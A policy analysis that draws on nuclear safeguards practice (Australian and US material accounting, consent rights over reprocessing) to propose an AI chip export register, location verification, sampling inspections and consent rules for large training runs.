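Australia exports almost all the uranium it mines and sells only to countries with which it has a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) lists 25 such agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan. Each agreement has an administrative arrangement, a confidential document below treaty status that sets out the working procedures.

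ASNO's *Output 1.3* describes how Australia accounts for the nuclear material it exports. ASNO records the shipper's weight for each consignment and notifies the authorities in the receiving country, which confirm that the shipment has arrived. If the receiver measures a different weight, ASNO corrects its record. Australia and the receiving country also report to the IAEA, which can compare the two reports. Each partner then reports annually to ASNO on the Australian-obligated material it holds, and ASNO reconciles the report with its own records, sometimes in person. In return, ASNO sends every partner an annual report on foreign-obligated material in Australia.

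The published totals, in tonnes, show what has become of the uranium:

| Australian-obligated material overseas | End of 2020 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 140,687 | 150,546 |
| Natural uranium | 34,273 | 38,483 |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 29,918 | 27,932 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 19,918 | 21,547 |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 217 | 232 |
| Separated plutonium | 1.5 | 11.1 (probably a misprint for 1.1) |
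| Total as published | 225,014.5 | 238,741 |

ASNO's accounts include 232 tonnes of plutonium, or about 29,000 significant quantities. This plutonium formed in foreign reactors and was never exported by Australia, but ASNO counts it through proportionality. ASNO also tracks the uranium as it moves between other countries. In 2023, it recorded 675 tonnes arriving in Britain for enrichment and 166 tonnes going to reactors in Ukraine.

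The 2023 figure for separated plutonium is printed as 11.1 tonnes, but the rows add up to the published total only if it is 1.1 tonnes. ASNO's internal records are presumably correct, but the stray digit adds ten tonnes, or 1,250 significant quantities, and a reader who didn't add up the column would not notice it.

Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from these accounts. The published table treats the European Union as one location and names no facilities. Until the end of 2020, Britain came under Australia's agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, so movements between Britain and the EU counted as internal transfers and did not appear. ASNO concluded that all Australian-obligated material was satisfactorily accounted for in 2020, but it based this mainly on its partners' reports. IAEA inspectors check the quantities of nuclear material at many of the same sites,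 which makes the conclusion more credible, but they don't check the Australian share.

Some records are very detailed. In May 2025, a Federal Register notice described 186 spent fuel assemblies that Australia wanted to send from its research reactor to France for reprocessing. They contained 425,145.70 grams of American-obligated uranium and 4,000.63 grams of American-obligated plutonium. The United States had these figures because Australia needed its approval for the transfer. Nobody had weighed the plutonium that precisely, because operators can't measure it accurately until a plant dissolves the fuel. They usually calculate the amount from the reactor's operating history.

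### What American auditors found

GAO's 2011 audit examined how well the United States could account for exported nuclear material that remained in the country that received it. Over about nine months, the auditors read all 27 American cooperation agreements then in force, studied export records, interviewed officials and visited four countries that held American material. They also asked the Energy Department and the NRC for a current list of American nuclear material overseas by country, facility and quantity, but neither agency provided one.

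The agencies had a database of exports going back to 1950, but it did not record whether a reactor had since used the material or a plant had reprocessed it. The officials who ran it told GAO that nobody should use it to estimate current inventories abroad.

The closest thing to a full count was a January 1993 NRC report, which Congress had ordered within 90 days, on the location and use of all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. The NRC estimated that 17,500 kg remained overseas, but the government could verify the location of only 1,160 kg, less than 7 percent. U.S. estimates matched those of partners in 22 cases and differed in six, and in another eight the partner did not reply in time. The matches must mostly have involved small holdings. The report said that work to resolve the differences was under way, but GAO found no evidence that anyone had completed it.

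The 16,000 kg of uranium was not necessarily missing. Energy Department officials believed that over 10,000 kg of it was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, and that those countries were protecting it adequately. They may well have been right, but nobody had checked the uranium's presumed location against an inventory.

Except for the agreement with China and three that predated 1978, every US agreement required the partner to report its inventory on request, or to let the IAEA do so. American officials had not asked systematically. They reconciled accounts every year with only five partners, and exchanged figures for each facility with only one of those. According to a 2010 Energy Department presentation, the report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom was a single page because Euratom gave only a combined total for its 27 member states. Officials admitted that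 they might not have accurate figures for the 21 partners with which they did no annual reconciliation.

U.S. agencies also had reasons not to ask partners for figures from each facility. The agreements are reciprocal, so asking Australia for them would have obliged the United States to report on hundreds of its own facilities that held Australian material. The Arms Control Association reports that the Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC all called comprehensive tracking unwarranted and impractical. They argued that IAEA safeguards already gave some assurance that partners were accounting for their material.

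That is a reasonable answer if the worry is that a country without nuclear weapons might divert plutonium, since the IAEA looks for missing plutonium regardless of which country has a claim on it. But it doesn't help the United States enforce rights that depend on knowing which material is American-obligated, such as its right to approve where a partner stores separated plutonium. The IAEA also inspects relatively little in countries with recognised nuclear arsenals, such as France.

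In a later report, GAO found that the agencies had still not compiled an inventory of American plutonium overseas and still considered doing so impractical. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported another GAO finding, that American officials had made no security visits in more than 20 years to 11 foreign sites that together held over 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department blamed political and technical difficulties, including access to important sites.

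### India's objection to separate tracking

American agencies told GAO that IAEA safeguards were sufficient. At the same time, India was making much the same argument to the United States and Canada, which wanted India to track their material separately.

India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India agreed to put its civil reactors under IAEA safeguards, but not its military facilities. Its cooperation agreement with the United States took effect that December, and it signed one with Canada in 2010. Trade could not properly begin until the governments had agreed on administrative arrangements. The United States and Canada both wanted India to identify their material and report regularly on where it was and what form it was in.

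The suppliers argued that they could not otherwise enforce their agreements. For example, if India did not say which spent fuel was American-obligated, the United States could not tell whether a reprocessing request needed its approval. The 2006 law that eased American requirements for India also required the President to keep track of nuclear exports there. Canada had an obvious precedent in India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

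India replied that all imported fuel would go to reactors under IAEA safeguards, and that it already had to report on those reactors to the IAEA. It considered a second set of accounts, with a separate report for each supplier, intrusive and unnecessary. Other countries, including Russia, were selling India fuel without insisting on such terms, which made the demand harder to sustain.

Canada was the first to settle with India. In November 2012 the two governments announced an arrangement under which a joint committee would exchange information, and the agreement took effect the following year. Critics in Canada complained that India had got easier terms than other buyers. In 2015 Cameco, Canada's largest uranium company, agreed to sell India about 3,000 tonnes.

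President Obama and Prime Minister Modi announced a settlement between the United States and India in January 2015, more than six years after the two countries' agreement took effect. Indian newspapers reported that Washington had given up separate tracking and would rely largely on IAEA safeguards. American officials said the arrangement met the requirements of US law. The governments did not publish the text, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much information the United States secured.

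Australia took much longer to settle with India. It signed an agreement in 2014, and John Carlson, a former head of ASNO, warned that without proper reports Australia would not know whether India was applying the agreed conditions to its uranium. According to The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India*, India's foreign secretary said the two sides had concluded an administrative arrangement but could not implement it because they disagreed about reporting. They resolved the disagreement after nearly two years of intensive talks, and World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) reported the signing on July 9. The arrangements under Australia's agreements are confidential, so this settlement is as hard to judge as the American one.

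India was right that separate accounts would do little to help the IAEA notice missing material at a safeguarded reactor. But the suppliers had a stronger case on consent rights, which are nearly useless if only the host knows when they apply. Neither kind of accounting would address the most common criticism of the trade, that imported fuel for civil reactors lets India keep more of its own uranium for weapons. A chip exporter would have the same problem with a host that gave imported accelerators to commercial customers and used its own for military work.

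### Making a right to information useful

The United States and Australia differ mainly in how they followed up on their agreements. Most US partners had to report if the United States asked, and it rarely did. Australia's partners have to report every year, and the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has staff who compare the reports with its own records. A chip agreement should therefore require reports on fixed dates and name the office that will check them. If a report is late or doesn't match the exporter's sales records, officials could hold up the next shipment until the host country explains why.

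A one-page report like Euratom's might list 50,000 American accelerators in a host country, and that total would stay the same if someone moved 5,000 of them to another building. The agreement would therefore need to require figures for each site. The two governments should settle the report's format before the first delivery, while the supplier can still withhold the goods. A chip exporter could use a common template and machine-readable reports from its first agreement. ASNO, which describes its own reconciliation as labour-intensive, is developing both with several partners decades after its first agreements took effect.

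In some ways chips would be easier to track than uranium. The Energy Department's worry about reciprocity would probably matter less, because few host countries have comparable claims on accelerators in the United States. Accelerators also come in whole units with serial numbers and don't blend together or decay, so a chip register would not need equivalence, proportionality or an allowance for measurement error. If the register lists 50,000 chips and an inspector finds only 49,990, ten are missing. However, computation has no balance equation, so an operator could leave a training run out of a report without creating a discrepancy in the chip count.

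## Keeping a register of exported chips

A chip register would correspond to a nuclear site's material account. It would list every exported accelerator with its owner and location, so a supplier state could check the list against the chips in a data center. The United States has no such list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that BIS create one, and points out that inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are in a building without a record of which chips should be there.

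### What goes into the register

Each entry would need at least the chip's identity, owner, site and status (for example, in transit, in use, under repair or scrapped).

The register should record each chip's serial number and public key. A serial number is easy to copy, but advanced AI chips also hold a unique secret key in their hardware, which is much harder to fake. To check a chip, a computer sends it a random number. The chip uses its secret key to turn the number into a signature, and the computer tests the signature against the public key in the register. A dummy with a copied serial number can't produce the right signature. A broken chip can't either, so the serial number is still needed to identify it.

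A workable set of filing rules might look like this:

| Event | Who files | What changes in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | New entry with serial number, public key and model |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | New owner, once the buyer confirms receipt |
| Installation | Owner | Site, and status "in use" |
| Repair | Owner and repair firm | Status "under repair", at the repair firm's address |
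| Replacement after a failure | Owner and manufacturer | Old entry closed and linked to the new chip's entry |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Entry closed, once the recycler confirms destruction |

Most of these events need reports from two parties, as nuclear transfers do. If a reseller reports selling 500 chips and the buyer never confirms the sale, the reseller remains the registered owner and has to explain where the chips are.

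An operator who wanted to divert chips might report them as broken, but BIS would have some idea of how many failures to expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the site with 50,000 accelerators would replace about 225 a year, and the operator would have to explain 1,000 reported failures. The rate is only a rough guide, because it is based on about five replacements a year and newer chips may fail more or less often. BIS could be more confident in the reports if it kept each chip's entry open until the manufacturer or a recycler had received the dead chip.

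Under an agreement between governments, chip owners could report to a national office in the host state, as nuclear operators do, and the office would pass the records to BIS. Without an agreement, BIS could require reports as a condition of the export licence. This condition should work reasonably well for the first buyer. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking re-exports from third countries would require cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments, which BIS may not get everywhere.

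### Easy to count, hard to follow

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, and the advantage grows with the size of the site, because a count of 500,000 chips can be as exact as a count of 500. A data center also does not have to stop work for a stocktake, because a working accelerator can identify itself over the network in a fraction of a second without being removed from its server.

The owners are harder to track. NVIDIA sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but many pass through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, then a distributor, then a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world. NVIDIA and the server builders are generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them. Nuclear material, by contrast, mostly belongs to utilities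 and state bodies that their own governments license and supervise.

Every transaction in this chain creates an opportunity for smuggling, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Georgetown University think tank CSET (Tavenner, 2026). *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the article in which Tavenner interviews him, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses that such estimates are very uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the schemes investigators have found.

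Some buyers are hard to identify even when their names are on the paperwork. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted NVIDIA chips to China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia, and examines the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. The register should therefore name each owner's ultimate parent company as well as the firm on the invoice.

AI chips also change hands more often than reactors do. A data center that replaces its 50,000 chips after four or five years might sell the old ones to hundreds of smaller buyers. If the register exempted small owners, a smuggler could buy through many of them. A better compromise would be to register every sale but require regular stock reports only from owners with more than a few hundred chips.

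### Records that already exist

American exporters file details of each shipment electronically before it leaves the country, and BIS can read the filings. BIS also has the quantities and end users named in licence applications. These records help to check what a company bought, but they do not show how many chips it still has, and BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a server builder elsewhere in Asia do not produce an American export filing.

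The closest thing to a material account is BIS's 2024 scheme for "data center validated end users", foreign data centers that can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Avellar and Grunewald report that these sites must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. BIS could extend the same duty to other large importers without inventing a new kind of report. But with six months between reports, an operator could move several thousand chips to another building, use them there for a 70-day training run, and bring them back before the next report was due.

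NVIDIA has a more up-to-date source in Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that customers can prove to BIS auditors where their chips are. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the software is free and open-source and also monitors whether the chips are working properly.

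Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, equivalent to about two sites with 50,000 chips each. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement. The announcement also leaves out universities, ordinary companies and resellers with chips in a warehouse. Since NVIDIA profits from the sales it would be policing, BIS would need to receive the data directly, or at least audit it often.

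Still, NVIDIA has considerable influence over its customers, and buyers may accept more oversight in return for quicker supply. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers there already face a new layer of compliance. But he said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips.

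### How to tell whether the register is true

A register's reliability depends on how well its entries are checked. Avellar and Grunewald's study, originally a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares ten checks that the United States could put in place within about a year: six on where chips are, two on who the buyer is, and two on what the chips are used for. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald favour checks that exporters or outside auditors could carry out. BIS would first have to set up a system for accrediting the auditors.

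These are the study's ratings for three of the methods that would use or support a register:

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Similar methods are | Low | Not invasive | None given |
| Random return requests | No | High | Relatively invasive | None given |
| Location checks by signal delay | No | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for chip software, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |

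A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find a method hard to evade. On-site inspection is the only other method rated "high". Of the two methods for checking how chips are used, comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business is rated "low", and auditing the computation that cloud companies supply is rated "medium". The ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than tests, and a few seem generous given the study's own account of how to defeat some of the methods.

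In a document check, auditors use invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building. Software could do much of the reading. But smugglers can forge papers, and an auditor has little power to demand records from a foreign reseller. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the checks would mainly show whether American companies and their foreign subsidiaries were selling directly to banned customers.

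### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check by signal delay uses the chip's secret key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most about 200 km away. It can't be in China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative, since the chip might be far away or the network might be congested.

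In practice, chips can be located to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid News. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but too coarse to tell one building in a city from another, and it may not separate Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. They also describe several ways to cheat. A smuggler could send the signal on a long detour, which adds delay and obscures the location. BIS could respond by investigating chips whose replies are persistently slow. If BIS estimated distance from typical internet delays, a smuggler could also use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it was. BIS could rule this out by accepting only very fast replies, since no signal can travel faster than light, but it would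 then need landmark servers near every large data center. A smuggler who took over a landmark server could report false times.

The checks also miss the shipping and warehouse stages, when a reseller might send the chips somewhere else, because a chip can't reply until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. A register would help close this gap. If a shipment were still listed as "in transit" three months after it left the factory and none of its chips had replied, BIS would know which reseller to contact.

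CSET reached a similar view of delay checks. Of the five types of location check it assessed, only physical inspections and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Its researchers then compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

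### Asking for chips back at random

BIS could also pick serial numbers from the register at random and tell the owners to send in those chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest allowing 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend the data center a spare in the meantime. BIS might start with places where it sees a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

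CSET is more sceptical, and found that "mail-in inspections", which work in much the same way, were not secure enough to meet its criteria. Someone could put the requested serial number on a different chip, though embassy staff could catch this by powering the chip up and checking its key. Someone could also meet the short deadline by flying a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon and posting it the next morning. This would be much harder with 100 chips than with one, so BIS should ask for them in batches.

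### How many chips to check

The necessary number of checks depends mainly on what share of the chips is missing. Suppose the register lists N chips at a site, m of them are missing, and BIS checks n at random. Each check has a chance of about m/N of picking a missing chip, so

chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^n.

For a 95 percent chance, this gives

n ≈ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m/N), or roughly 3 ÷ (m/N) when few chips are missing.

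If 500 of the 50,000 accelerators are missing, m/N is 1 percent and BIS needs about 300 checks. If 760 are missing, just enough to exceed the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, about 200 checks are enough. IAEA inspectors set sample sizes similarly, starting from how many items a state would have to take to get enough material for a bomb.

| Missing from a site of 50,000 | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
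|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 30 |
| 760 | about 200 |
| 500 | about 300 |
| 50 | about 3,000 |

The chance of detecting missing chips depends more on the share missing than on the number, so BIS should sample each large site separately. If it sampled from a national list of a million chips, it would need about 6,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 500 were missing.

The formula assumes that BIS chooses which chips to check at random, that the operator can't predict the choice, and that nobody can pass off a missing chip as present. If fakes fool the inspectors half the time, BIS needs about 600 checks instead of 300 to detect a loss of 500 chips. The register also has to be complete, because BIS can't choose a chip that isn't in it.

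Sampling also assumes that an honest operator will pass every check, which may be its least realistic assumption. Suppose no chips are missing, but couriers deliver 1 percent of the requested chips late. Out of 300 requests, BIS would expect three failures, the same number as at a site where 500 chips had disappeared. It would have to follow up each failure before drawing any conclusion.

Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centers already replace. That is true if BIS asks for a few, but 300 requests a year at one site would exceed its 225 expected failures. Newer hardware also makes removal more disruptive. In NVIDIA's GB200, for example, two accelerators share a board with an ordinary processor, so removing one accelerator means removing both. BIS would do better to check all 50,000 chips by signal delay and ask for perhaps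 30 of them back to confirm that the replies come from genuine chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last necessary approval on December 3. As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it.

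The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could choose facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. These options would produce very different registers. Location signals could update the entries every day, whereas an attestation might be little more than a signed statement that all the chips were accounted for.

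Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits or inventories without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness, because an operator who knows the date can bring missing chips back before the audit, and the sampling formula then no longer applies. Commerce could fix this in its regulations. The text also seems to apply only when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it might not cover chips already running in foreign data centers.

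The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not comment on his account. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that tracking is feasible for at least some customers, but running it on 100,000 chips does not prove it would work against determined smugglers.

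### What a perfect register would show

Even a fully accurate register would show only where each chip was and who owned it, not how it was used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which would have the same register entry whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

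This is already a practical problem in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data center company with an office there, sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. A company that did this with chips it owned and kept at the registered address would pass every check on the register.

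## Consent over resale, remote access and large training runs

Even with a complete chip register, a supplier state could not stop a company such as Megaspeed from renting its chips to customers the supplier would have refused. Nuclear suppliers have a similar problem with spent fuel, which a host could sell, ship abroad or reprocess long after the original sale. They keep consent rights over such acts, so the host needs their approval first.

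### What a nuclear partner has to ask about

Three of the nine conditions in a Section 123 agreement are consent rights. They cover "retransfer" to another country, even if only for processing; reprocessing, enrichment and other "alteration in form or content"; and where separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium are stored. Alteration includes smaller steps, such as cutting open a used fuel rod to study it or pressing plutonium powder into fuel pellets.

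Routine reactor operation does not require consent. A utility can load American-supplied fuel, run its reactor for 18 months and move the spent fuel to a cooling pool without consulting the US government. Consent rights are workable partly because the acts that need consent are rare, slow and hard to hide.

Some requests go through more checks than the Energy Department's published finding and 15-day wait. Kerr and Nikitin explain that Congress must have at least 15 days of continuous session to consider a partner's request to reprocess fuel, to send it to a third country for reprocessing, or to later pass on more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium. If the State, Energy or Defense Department or the NRC thinks an arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department writes an assessment, normally within 60 days. For transfers of more than 2 kg of plutonium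 or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, the Energy Department also asks the Defense Department whether the material will be safe from theft.

To answer these questions, officials need to know how much material is involved and in what form, which plant will handle it and where the product will go. The partner has no approval until they finish, however long that takes.

### Asking each time or approving in advance

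Japan has operated under both systems. It finished its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, in the 1970s, but could not process American-supplied fuel there without US consent. In 1977 the Carter administration allowed Japan to process up to 99 tonnes over two years. From 1978 Japan also asked for US approval to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The two governments continued to make such arrangements for a decade.

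The 1988 agreement between the United States and Japan replaced case-by-case requests with advance consent. According to Kerr and Nikitin, it approved transfers of spent fuel to Europe for 30 years, and a separate arrangement that October did the same for shipping the separated plutonium back by sea. The agreement also let Japan reprocess spent fuel at its own listed plants. Japanese utilities could sign long contracts without worrying that a new American president would refuse the next shipment.

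In exchange, the United States gave up a regular opportunity to ask what Japan planned to do with each batch of plutonium. Japan's stock later grew to more than 44 tonnes, or about 5,500 significant quantities. Case-by-case consent might not have prevented this, because American officials usually approved Japan's requests, but they would have had to look at the growing stock each time.

Euratom resisted consent rights for much longer. Its older agreement gave the United States no right of consent over reprocessing inside the member states, and from 1980 American presidents renewed an exemption every year so that exports could continue. The agreement that took effect in April 1996 included the right, but the United States also consented in advance to reprocessing within the members' civil nuclear programmes, which covered most cases.

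South Korea's 2015 agreement gives advance consent only for examining used fuel and for the early stages of research on a different reprocessing method, both at named facilities. A joint commission considers anything further, including enrichment below 20 percent, and the two governments must then agree in writing. India has advance consent to reprocess, but only after it builds a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. The 2010 arrangement covers two such plants, and a third would need a new arrangement that Congress could review.

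The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing at home, which an American spokesman called "the gold standard" in 2010, but it has advance consent to send spent fuel to France or Britain. The United States also promised that the UAE could reopen the talks if a neighbour was offered better terms. That promise may limit what American negotiators can offer other partners.

| Partner | Terms for reprocessing | When the United States learns of it |
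|---|---|---|
| Japan before 1988 | Consent for each transfer or limited campaign | Before each one |
| Japan since 1988 | Advance consent | During negotiation, then from reports |
| Euratom since 1996 | Advance consent within civil programmes | During negotiation, then from yearly totals |
| India | Advance consent at approved plants | When India proposes a plant |
| South Korea | Advance consent for some research | When South Korea wants to go further |
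| UAE | None at home, advance consent for France and Britain | Any sign of reprocessing at home is evidence of a breach |

Advance consent for named plants is probably the most useful of these for a chip exporter. The supplier learns of every new place where the risky work could happen, without being told about every batch. BIS already approves some data centers in advance as validated end users under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). But the approval covers only the supply of chips, and a customer does not need a new one to start a large training run.

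A supplier also learns from requests only if the host is willing to make them. Japan asked because it expected approval. A host that expects a refusal may abandon the plan, which could be what the supplier wants, or carry it out in secret.

### The remote-access rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to a consent right in American chip controls. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this requirement to data centers anywhere in the world and to indirect access, such as through a reseller. It reviews applications case by case.

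"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across the chips that serve these companies. That is about 760 H100-class accelerators, or about 250 chips with three times the TPP. The rule doesn't limit how long a customer may use the chips, so a customer could do a good deal of training below the threshold by running them for a long time.

An operator can't avoid the rule simply by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. There is also no exemption for foreign-made servers that contain only a small share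 of American parts.

The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. Suppose the owner of the 50,000-accelerator site bought its chips to serve European banks, and two years later a Chinese AI company asks to rent 1,000 of them. The chips would not move, but American export law treats a change in end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need a licence. The owner or operator would have to get a licence before the Chinese company passed the threshold, even if the owner had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

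Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". This is a sudden change for operators, because BIS (2026) had reassured legitimate data centers in guidance dated May 31 that they did not have to stop work that was otherwise consistent with the export rules. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legality of some earlier deployments contestable.

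Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, do not need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a recommender runs on the same chips as a language model, and the exemption depends on the kind of work the customer does, which an operator can't learn from the customer's name. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 accelerators for recommendations and use them at night to train another kind of model.

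The separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly, so they should give BIS a fairly current list of the chips American companies are taking into the five countries. If the reports only describe deliveries, however, BIS will not learn from them who rents the chips afterwards.

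### How close the rule comes to a consent right

A data center owner who wants to rent 1,000 accelerators to a Chinese company is in much the same position as a utility that wants to reprocess spent fuel. Each received the goods lawfully years ago, now wants to do something new with them, and first needs approval from an agency in Washington.

But the utility's government accepted this condition in an agreement, while the chip licence rests only on American law. If the data center's owner ignores the licence, BIS can't count on a local regulator to open the customer accounts or stop the service.

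Nuclear consent also depends mainly on what the recipient wants to do, while the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is. An operator needs a licence to rent 800 H100-class chips to a Chinese company that will use them to run a chatbot. A French or Emirati company could rent 40,000 chips in the same building and train a very large model without anyone asking BIS. This fits the rule's stated aim, which is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, but it is much less useful to a supplier state that wants to know about large training runs in general.

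The same aim discourages applications. Although BIS promises case-by-case review, many operators will expect a refusal and drop the customer instead of applying. BIS would then reduce Chinese access without receiving any descriptions of training runs. By contrast, the January rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), offered licences to buyers who met a list of conditions, including strict screening of remote users. Buyers had a reason to supply information because they might get chips in return.

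### Designing consent for training runs

The United States has come closer to regulating training itself. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have let validated end users fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) only if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit would have been 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. BIS did not restrict ordinary use of the models through online services. These terms disappeared in November with the rest of the rule's controls on model weights, but they show that American officials were willing to make a limit on training a condition of receiving chips.

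A consent right would need at least four terms. The right-hand column gives one possible version for an agreement with a friendly host state.

| Term | Nuclear practice | Possible version for training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed act, such as reprocessing | A booking big enough for 10^26 FLOP |
| Notice | At least 15 days after publication, often longer | 30 days before the run starts |
| Criteria | Effect on American security, risk of proliferation, timely warning | Who the developer is, who will hold the model, how secure it will be |
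| If no answer comes | The partner may not proceed | The run may proceed, except for restricted customers |

The trigger is the hardest to write, because nobody can count the FLOP in a training run before it happens. A booking is visible earlier. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100-class accelerator performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so

10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A customer that books all 50,000 accelerators reaches the threshold in 59 days, and one that books 10,000 takes almost ten months. To allow for different chips, the agreement could measure use as each chip's TPP multiplied by the days booked, which puts the threshold at about 46 billion TPP-days. Officials would want some margin below this figure, because a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers gets roughly twice as many operations from the same TPP.

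Many bookings of this size would be for inference. For these, the customer could file a short declaration that it will not train a model and receive approval automatically. This would resemble the routine operation of a reactor, except that a data center operator can switch to the controlled activity without building anything. A false declaration should therefore count as a breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

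Thirty days' notice could cost the operator $72 million if all 50,000 accelerators stood idle for that long, at an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour. But developers usually book large clusters well ahead, and the operator could rent the chips out for inference while it waited. The supplier could also give trusted developers advance consent for a year's planned runs and require only notice before each one began.

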